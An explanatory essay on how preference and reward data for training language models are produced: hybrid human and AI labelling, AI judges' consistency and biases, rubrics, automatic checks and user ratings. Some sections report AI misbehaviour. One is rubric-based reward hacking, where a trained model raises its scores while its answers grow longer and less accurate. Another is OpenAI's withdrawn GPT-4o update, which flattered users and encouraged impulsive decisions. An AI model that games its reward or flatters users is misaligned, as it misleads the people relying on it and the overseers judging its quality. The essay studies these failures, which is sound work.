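A developer who can afford some human labels has to decide where to use them. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels, then used it to decide whether a person or an AI should label each pair of responses. The best mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex aims. This may be because AI labels the obvious cases well enough, while people also struggle with the hardest ones.

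*RLTHF* (2025) labels every pair with AI, trains a reward model on those labels, and uses the model's scores to find labels that are probably wrong. People correct those labels, and the process repeats. The paper claims that this matches full human annotation with 6–7% of the human work, on Bai and colleagues' dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. If AI labels are wrong on 25% of pairs, correcting 7% of all pairs leaves at least 18% wrong. Any further improvement must come from the reward model applying what it learned from the corrections to other pairs. This is plausible when errors follow a pattern, such as a preference for long summaries, but 7% may not be enough on other data.

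*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human and AI labeling on the largest scale. Its developers collected 40 million existing preference pairs, most containing synthetic text, and improved the labels in two stages.

In the first stage, trained annotators verified labels using search engines and language models, but made the final decisions themselves. The developers trained a reward model and checked it against these verified labels. For each verified pair, they retrieved up to eight similar unverified ones, with more where the reward model's prediction was wrong or uncertain. They retrieved one pair if the reward model gave the verified label a probability of 90%, four at 60%, and eight at 50% or less. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their instructions. The developers repeated this process eight times.

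The second stage used no human labels. The developers trained another reward model on only the verified pairs, then used both reward models and the language models to decide which of the remaining labels to trust. They kept 26 million pairs. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. It also matched human judgements on an internal test 81.2% of the time, against 74.3% for GPT-4o.

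A smaller experiment suggests that human work was essential. Filtering extra data with language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Annotators also needed help. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a description of what a good answer to the prompt should contain, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. Since the three sets of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points to begin with, unaided human labels may have added nothing. The language models in this experiment were older, and current models might do better without human guidance.

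The amount of human work is uncertain because the published figures conflict. The total is under 500,000 verified pairs, less than 2% of the training data, but the weekly rate would have produced only about 80,000 to 120,000 pairs in nine months.

### Mixed schemes without new human labels

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, April 2026) uses a model's agreement with itself to decide which labels to check. The model answers each reasoning problem eight times. If it answers 42 five times, 40 twice and 36 once, a response with the answer 42 becomes the chosen one and the response with 36 the rejected one. The method sends pairs with little agreement to an expert, along with some high-agreement pairs from problems unlike those the model has already solved correctly. The model trains on the other high-agreement pairs unchecked, and also writes new problems similar to the ones it can solve.

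The oracle labelled 300 pairs in each of four rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, CoAct raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 23.5% to 43.6%. With only the oracle's labels, the model reached 36.4%, so the AI labels and the new problems together added 7.2 points. The best competing rule for selecting pairs reached 39.4% with the same number of oracle labels. Across two models and three sets of problems, CoAct's final lead over its best competitor ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 points.

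In the main experiments, the oracle was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, and no people labelled anything, although Xu and colleagues present the method as collaboration between people and AI. The results show that a few reliable labels can make cheap ones more useful in mathematics and science, where an answer key exists. They don't show that the method would work with inconsistent annotators or on questions of taste.

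A theorem in the same paper compares training on $N_o$ clean labels with training on these plus $N_{ai}$ AI labels, a share ε of which are randomly reversed. Without the AI labels, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible model is larger by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{N_{ai}(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

With 1,200 clean labels and 10,000 AI labels that are wrong 20% of the time, the factor is 2. The term $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is the same discount that applies to noisy human labels, and it also assumes that errors are random. If a judge always prefers confident answers, its errors don't cancel out, however many labels the developer buys.

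Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a very small model on some human labels and used it to label the remaining pairs. They then trained a larger model with DPO and gave each pair a weight of

$$C = 2\,\sigma(\text{score gap}) - 1$$

A pair with a gap of 3 points gets a weight of 0.91, and a pair with a gap of 0.2 points gets 0.10, so the clearer pair counts about nine times as much. In a reported experiment on Bai and colleagues' data, using human labels for 20% of the pairs (about 34,000) led to a better model than ordinary DPO with human labels for all of them.

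This result is possible because a small model trained on thousands of inconsistent labels can learn the patterns they share without reproducing many of the individual mistakes, so its labels can be more accurate than the ones it learned from. Weighting may also have helped, since the human baseline counted close and clear pairs equally. A fairer test would apply the same weights to the human labels. Afzali and colleagues also ran each experiment only once and measured success with a reward model, which may favour the kind of response that most annotators choose.

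| Method | Human labels | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLTHF* | 6–7% of the full human work | Full human annotation | About equal, according to its developers |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Under 500,000 verified pairs | Best earlier open reward model | 85.8% against 73.8% on seven benchmarks |
| Xu and colleagues | None (1,200 labels from GPT-5 with answers) | Best competing selection rule | 43.6% against 39.4% on GSM8K |
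| Afzali and colleagues | About 34,000, or 20% of the dataset | DPO with all the human labels | Better, according to a reward model |

### Consistency, agreement and correctness

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it sees the same pair again. It agrees with people if it chooses what they choose, and it is correct if it picks the better response, where a right answer exists. A judge can be consistent and agree with people without being correct. For example, it might always pick the confident answer that recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes for the number theory problem, as most annotators do, even though the other response is better.

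AI judges don't always give the same verdict on the same item. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on the same items with the same settings. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks one of two conversations or calls a tie, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. A developer can force consistency by turning off random sampling, so that the model always chooses its most probable output, but this hides the model's uncertainty and didn't make the judges better. When the task was to spot factual errors in summaries, the best model matched human labels 79.2% of the time without sampling and 79.4% in an average run with sampling. Taking the majority of three runs reduced the effect of the uncertainty slightly, raising agreement to 80.6%.

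A judge can also be very consistent yet agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models that run on an ordinary computer score responses from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average score from nine people (0.275 and 0.340, respectively). LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. A constant error would not affect preference labels, which depend only on which response scores higher, but a low correlation means the judge often ranks responses differently from people.

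The judged responses came from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, far weaker than the models developers now train, and both judges are old. The nine people agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967, which is very unusual for ratings of quality. These conditions make the experiment poor evidence of how well current judges perform, though it is still good evidence that consistency and agreement don't always go together.

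In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, to judge pairs of research proposals, showing each pair in both orders. Two researchers also ranked proposals on ten topics by the same five criteria. The judges agreed exactly with a person in 63.7% to 65.0% of comparisons, while the two researchers agreed exactly with each other in 44.0%. Most of the disagreements involved one side calling a tie. The judges and researchers picked opposite winners in 7.3% to 10.0% of comparisons, and the two researchers did so in 10.0%. On this task, the judges seem to contradict people about as rarely as people contradict each other, though the exact percentages could easily change in a test with more than two raters and ten topics.

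Correctness needs a separate test with known answers. In JudgeBench, judges compare answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where one answer is objectively right. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that GPT-4o scored 59.8%, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 86.2% at its highest. Extra reasoning evidently helps a judge find mistakes. These models are well behind the current ones, so developers should test their own judge rather than rely on published scores.

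### When judges agree and people don't

Language models used as judges often agree with each other more than people do. In the test of annotators for *TaP*, three PhD students agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of pairs, and six language models on 90% to 96%. On average, a model and a student agreed on about 83%. If each model independently departed from the students' usual answer on 15% of pairs, two models would agree only about 75% of the time. The models clearly departed from that answer on many of the same pairs, so five such judges provide much less evidence than five independent ones.

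One possible explanation for high agreement between an AI judge and people is that the judge labels more reliably than they do. Suppose people all have the same preferences but record them correctly only 80% of the time, while the judge is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, two people will agree on 68% of pairs, and the judge will agree with a person on 74%.

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 70% of people want one response in every pair and 30% want the other. Two randomly chosen people will agree 58% of the time. A judge that always takes the majority's side will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and similar judges will always agree with each other. The judge again looks more reliable than a person, although 30% of people never get the response they want. The developer needs repeated labels from the same people to tell these cases apart.

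Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge reacts to this kind of conflict. They gave it pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and let it declare a winner or a tie. The table shows how often it named a winner:

| What people thought of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Had diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
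| Strongly preferred opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed, even though it did declare ties on many pairs that people considered equal. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often when people disagreed, but not when they disagreed most strongly. A judge that applies one standard can presumably choose easily between two very different responses, which are also the ones that people with different standards disagree about.

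An AI judge may be right to pick a winner if 60% of people prefer that response, but recording the verdict as an ordinary preference label can mislead training. A 60–40 split among people supports only a small gap between the two responses' scores. If five AI judges all choose the majority's response, the data look unanimous and training will keep widening the gap.

The judge also tended to favour certain kinds of response. On disputed pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, it chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it chose the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time and rejected a plain statement that the model can't comply 71% of the time. When a prompt was ambiguous, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked the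 user what they meant. A developer who wants short refusals and clarifying questions would therefore get labels that favour the opposite behaviour. These tests used a general judging prompt, so stating the policy in the principles might correct much of the bias, but the developer would have to check whether it did.

### Where AI labels are the better choice

AI labels have the clearest advantage where a person can't easily see which response is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that its annotators were often not experts in the mathematics or code they had to judge, and that language models with search and other tools were faster and more reliable on such pairs. In its relabelling test on objective tasks, people without AI tools matched 81% of the verified labels, language models without human guidance matched 75%, and a language model given both human guidance and similar human-labelled examples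 matched 93%.

The comparison favours the guided model somewhat, because people had used language models to produce the verified labels. The general point is still convincing, because a model with the right tools can run a program on twenty inputs or look up every reference in a long answer, which a person can't do in five minutes. A script that opened web links would have done better than the annotators who preferred responses with broken ones.

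AI models are also useful for labeling preferences according to a written policy. If a developer decides that its model should discuss fictional revolutions but not real attacks, an AI judge can apply that policy to a million pairs of responses, then relabel them the next day if the policy changes. Hiring people to do this would cost millions of dollars and take months. It would also expose them to harmful material, and each person would interpret the policy a little differently.

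AI models are also a good way to reduce slips. Repeated runs average out the random part of a model's errors, much as a majority vote does for annotators. At the prices assumed above, running a leading model three times in each order costs about 21 cents, whereas three human judgements cost $9.38.

### What people still have to supply

Someone has to decide what the judge should reward. A model asked to pick the "better" response will apply whatever standard it learned in training, which may reflect its developer's annotators, the habits of online writing or an earlier judge. A judge that reliably picks the long answer to the necklace question applies one taste to every user, and more AI labelling will not reveal that many users wanted the short answer.

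The *Skywork-Reward-V2* procedure has this limitation even though people verified the labels. Its annotators followed criteria that language models had drafted for each pair, prioritized objective questions with little controversy, and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better. The developers acknowledge that this approach may miss minority preferences. It is a sensible way to produce clean labels, but the reward model learns least about the questions on which people disagree.

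People also have to check the judge, because a model trained on a judge's labels will score well when the same judge evaluates it. If the judge overvalues numbered lists, training will produce more of them, and the judge will rate this as an improvement. Evaluating with a different judge helps only if it doesn't share the bias, and the agreement rates in *TaP* suggest that judges share many biases.

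Checking the AI judge against people doesn't require much human data. In the worked budget, labels from three people on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs would cost about $9,400. This would be enough to estimate how often the judge agrees with the majority, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, or closer to ten for a category with only 100 pairs. The developer should keep each person's answers and have the same people label some of the pairs again. If people correct themselves on a pair, the judge may have been right. If they stand by opposite answers, they disagree about the pair, and the developer should not add the judge's label to the training data as if everyone agreed.

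Developers could also ask the judge to predict what share of people would prefer each response, instead of picking a winner. When people disagree about whether a model should have refused a request, a predicted 60–40 split would be far more useful than a confident verdict. But a judge can produce a plausible percentage for any pair, and developers can check whether its percentages are right only by collecting labels from many different people.

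## Written criteria, automatic checks and user feedback in place of comparisons

Developers can also train a model without asking anyone which of two responses is better. They can write down what a good response must contain, have a program check the response, or use ratings from a product's users. These methods can cost far less per response than a human comparison, but they still depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the criteria, supplied the correct answer or gave the rating.

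### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for a response, usually written for one prompt, with a weight for each criterion. An AI judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write this as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

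One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows how three possible answers score on three of the rubric's seven criteria, using the weights from the experiments.

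| Criterion | Weight | Gives all 780 units | Calculates 780, gives 150, no reason | Gives 150 with the reason, no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The answer that recommends the full dose is dangerous, yet it earns more than a third of the available reward. The algorithm samples 16 responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable, so training would reinforce this answer if the other 15 scored lower on average. A developer could avoid this by setting the reward to zero whenever a response fails a safety criterion.

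Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results without the formula, by having the judge read all the criteria together and give each response a single score from 1 to 10. The developer then doesn't have to choose exact weights, but also can't see how the judge weighed the criteria.

### Two experiments from 2025

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one experiment, they held out 1,000 conversations for testing and compared several sources of reward:

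| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the judge a reference answer. Rubrics added another three or four points, and an AI-written rubric without a reference answer was practically no better than a plain score with a reference answer. The AI-written and human rubrics did about equally well. Apparently the same AI-rubric set-up scored 37.2% in another experiment, so a gap of one point means little.

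On the full benchmark, the relative gain over the judge's plain scores was up to 31%. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and scored the responses in that test, so some of the gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions where the judge's preferences hardly matter.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used rubrics to produce preference pairs without human labels. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read good and bad responses to each of 130,000 user requests, listed the ways a response could fail, and turned them into weighted yes-or-no questions. It then scored two new responses 25 times on every question, and a program checked any requirement that code could test. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question,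 labelled the higher-scoring response as chosen, and trained a smaller Qwen model with DPO.

| Source of the preference labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
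| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Checklists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists came first on IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows explicit requirements. The Skywork reward model did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which measure general preference, and led by more than four points on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore too broad. A checklist covers what the user asked for, but a reward model can also learn qualities people like but don't ask for. In safety tests, checklist scores identified the better response 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the Skywork model.

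Scoring the responses took about four days on eight GPUs. At the $3 per GPU hour assumed earlier, that is roughly $2,200, or less than two cents per pair.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Training a model on a rubric can raise its rubric score while making its answers worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science rubrics, then had three stronger models check the results. Their company, Scale AI, had also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*.

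Some of the false progress came from the training judge's mistakes. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was to credit an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might credit an answer that gives the right dose but no time period.

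A better judge didn't solve the other problem, which was with the rubrics themselves. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

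The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward a response for including things. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for inclusion and only 8.6% to checking facts or avoiding something undesirable. An answer to the bicarbonate question could meet all three criteria above, add a wrong dose of potassium, and still score 1. During training, the model's answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

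Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they ran each training configuration only once. AI models made all the final comparisons, so the experiment doesn't establish that patients or doctors would prefer the original answers. A bias towards long answers can't explain the result, because the judges preferred the shorter ones when they judged without the rubric.

The checklist researchers ran into the same problem when early versions of their model described the response they would give instead of giving it. They added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring responses on a random selection of the criteria at each training step, which should make it harder for a model to learn one template that satisfies them all. This method still can't penalise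 an error that no criterion mentions.

### What experts cost and where they disagree

Rubrics replace many short judgements with fewer, more expensive hours of expert work. If a specialist takes half an hour to write a rubric, it would cost $112.50 at the worked budget's higher rate of $150 an hour plus the vendor's share. That is the same as having three specialists each judge two preference pairs. Rubrics for 5,000 prompts would cost $562,500, a fifth of the $2.81 million bill for labelling 50,000 pairs.

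The rubric also stays useful longer than preference labels, because it can score any number of new responses to the same prompt. It still needs revision when the model learns to satisfy the criteria without answering well. Language models can write rubrics much more cheaply, but the HealthBench results suggest that they need a good reference answer, which may take an expert's time.

AI-written rubrics also copy mistakes from the prompt. One science question in *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably meaning emulsifiers. The rubric repeats the word and gives a weight of 4 out of 5 to explaining what immulcifiers do, so a response that says they don't exist could lose points.

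Experts disagree about grading criteria much as annotators disagree about which response is better. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three people trained in grading business cases independently wrote rubrics for the same ten tasks. All three could read the instructor's solution. Their rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and pairs of rubrics differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. Each person then used their own rubric to grade the same AI response. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and in one case the scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

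These figures are rough because they come from only ten tasks and three graders, and they combine differences between the rubrics with differences in how strictly people applied them. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) separates the two for AI-written rubrics. Three rubrics generated for the same programming task were almost identical in average length, but switching rubrics changed a solution's score about four times as much as rerunning the judge with the same rubric. Rerunning the judge with one rubric would therefore miss most of the inconsistency.

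Raters who use the same rubric can still disagree. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two people applying the same criteria to AI-generated images interpreted some of the criteria differently. In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 78.5% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.53.

Choosing the weights also requires judgement. In the bicarbonate table, the answer with the calculation scores 0.74 and the answer with the explanation scores 0.63. A doctor who thinks the explanation is essential and the calculation only important would swap the two weights and reverse the result. Weights don't always matter this much in practice. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model's score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%.

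Some criteria take a side in a moral dispute. *Judging the Judges* (2026) quotes a rubric that treats it as essential for a response to state clearly that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, even though the donation might save her mother's life. If 100 annotators had compared two answers to this question, they would probably have disagreed. With the rubric, one author's view determines the reward for every response, and the training data contain no sign of disagreement. But the view is written down, so a reviewer can find it and object, which is hard to do with a reward model's scores.

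On questions of taste, written criteria have the same drawback as detailed instructions to annotators, because the person who writes them chooses for users who haven't stated a preference. For example, a rubric for an answer about gold and silver necklaces could favour a long answer by requiring it to cover price, durability and skin tone, or a short one by setting a limit of 60 words.

### Answers that a program can check

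For some tasks a program can replace the judge. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, run code against a set of tests, or check that a response is under 100 words. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the rubric formula, this corresponds to a single criterion with a reward of 1 or 0.

A program gives the same verdict every time, so it avoids human raters' slips and changes of mind, but it can still check the wrong thing. In an example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, a user asked for a Spanish translation, and one response was a jumble of several languages. The program that tested whether the text was Spanish gave it 100 out of 100, while the AI judge, using the same checklist, gave it 0. On FollowBench, using both programs and the judge worked better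 (75.3%) than using only programs (73.6%) or only the judge (73.8%).

Checking only the final answer also rewards correct results reached by faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work that uses rubrics to penalise unsound steps in mathematics. It cites other work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics gave better results than using either alone.

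Developers can also use problems with known answers to create preference pairs. If the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right three times, each correct response can be preferred over each of the five incorrect ones, which gives 15 pairs for DPO without an annotator. All the responses come from the current model, so the data are on-policy. The method needs at least one correct and one incorrect response to each problem. With eight attempts, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will produce usable pairs in 57% of cases, but a model that solves it 1% of the time will do so in only 8%.

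These pairs have less random noise than human labels, but an error in the answer key does more damage than an annotator's mistake because it can reverse every pair for that problem. The labels also reflect only correctness, so a muddled solution with the right answer always ranks above a clear one with an arithmetic mistake on the last line. That ranking makes sense when only the answer matters, but less so when training a model to tutor students.

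### Paying for the correct answers

Automatic checks need a verified answer for each new mathematics problem and tests for each programming task. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that these are often costly to obtain. If a specialist took 15 minutes per problem at the higher rate in the worked budget, answers to 10,000 problems would cost $562,500, including the vendor's share.

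One way to avoid the expense is to treat the model's most common answer as correct. If five of its eight attempts at a problem give 42 and three give 40, training rewards 42. If the correct answer is 40, the model becomes more likely to repeat its mistake, and the next majority is more likely to be wrong too. In the researchers' tests, models trained this way improved at first and then rapidly got worse.

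Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore buy some of the answers. To decide which, they use the training algorithm's own measure of how much to encourage each response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a response that counts as correct and 0 otherwise. They calculate this list of numbers twice, once with the true answer and once with the majority's, and measure the distance between the two lists. In the example, the two lists are exact opposites, and the distance is 5.7, the largest possible for eight attempts. If none of the eight attempts had been correct, it would have been 2.8. Buying the answer is therefore most valuable when a wrong majority outvotes a correct minority.

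The developer can't calculate the distance before buying the answer, so the method trains two small classifiers to predict it from signs such as how the model's answers are distributed and how long they are. It keeps the majority's answer where that looks reliable, buys the answer where a correction would help most, and drops the remaining problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests:

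| Correct answers used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by the method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems was no better than labelling none, because wrong majority answers on the other problems still misled the model. Using the new method to choose which problems to label brought two of the three models within about a point of their scores with full labelling. The third, with 4 billion parameters, remained four points behind.

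The researchers took the answers from an existing dataset, so they didn't measure what an expert would charge or how often an expert would be wrong. People may well take longer to solve the problems on which the model is confidently mistaken, in which case a fifth of the answers would cost more than a fifth of what the full set would.

### Ratings from users

Chatbot users produce preference data at almost no cost when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The ratings are plentiful, concern the current model's responses, and come from people with real questions. But most users have seen only one response, so a thumbs-up doesn't show that they would prefer that response to another.

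Only some users rate responses, and they may not be typical. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people receive candid criticism of their business plans. Of these, 700 find it useful and 1% of them click thumbs-up, while the other 300 are annoyed and 5% of them click thumbs-down. That gives 7 positive ratings and 15 negative ones, so 32% are positive. Another 1,000 people receive flattery. Of these, 600 like it and 4% of them click thumbs-up, while 1% of the other 400 click thumbs-down. That gives 24 positive ratings and 4 negative ones, so 86% are positive. Flattery gets a much higher rating even though it satisfied fewer people. Collecting more ratings would not correct this error.

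Even if every user left a rating, the ratings would measure how people felt when they read the response. Someone whose plan fails six months later can't go back and change a thumbs-up, and probably wouldn't connect the failure to the response.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

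According to the longer account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed its system prompt. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

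OpenAI says it released the model because its standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. None of its release tests measured sycophancy.

The cause is less certain. In its short explanation, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer one, which it calls an early assessment, it suggests that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

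Neither account reports retraining the model without the ratings while leaving everything else unchanged, which would separate these causes. The case therefore doesn't prove that thumbs-up data made GPT-4o sycophantic, but it does show that asking users which version they like can miss the problem, since the trial users' approval was one of OpenAI's reasons for going ahead. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This suggests that it would be safer to use the ratings to find responses for someone to examine than to use them as a reward.

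### What developers say they use now

OpenAI's longer account also describes how it trained ChatGPT's models in 2025. The models first learned from ideal responses written by people or existing models. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, combining reward signals for whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and popular with users. OpenAI doesn't say whether its main reward signal came from paid comparisons, AI labels or both, but it says it compared versions before release partly by asking users to choose between side-by-side responses.

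Nvidia still uses human comparisons to train its reward model for helpfulness, according to its 2026 report *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. InstructGPT used them more broadly, as the source of the reward for every kind of task.

One developer's report can't show what other developers do, and a report that mentions only a "reward model" may leave out who labelled the model's training data.
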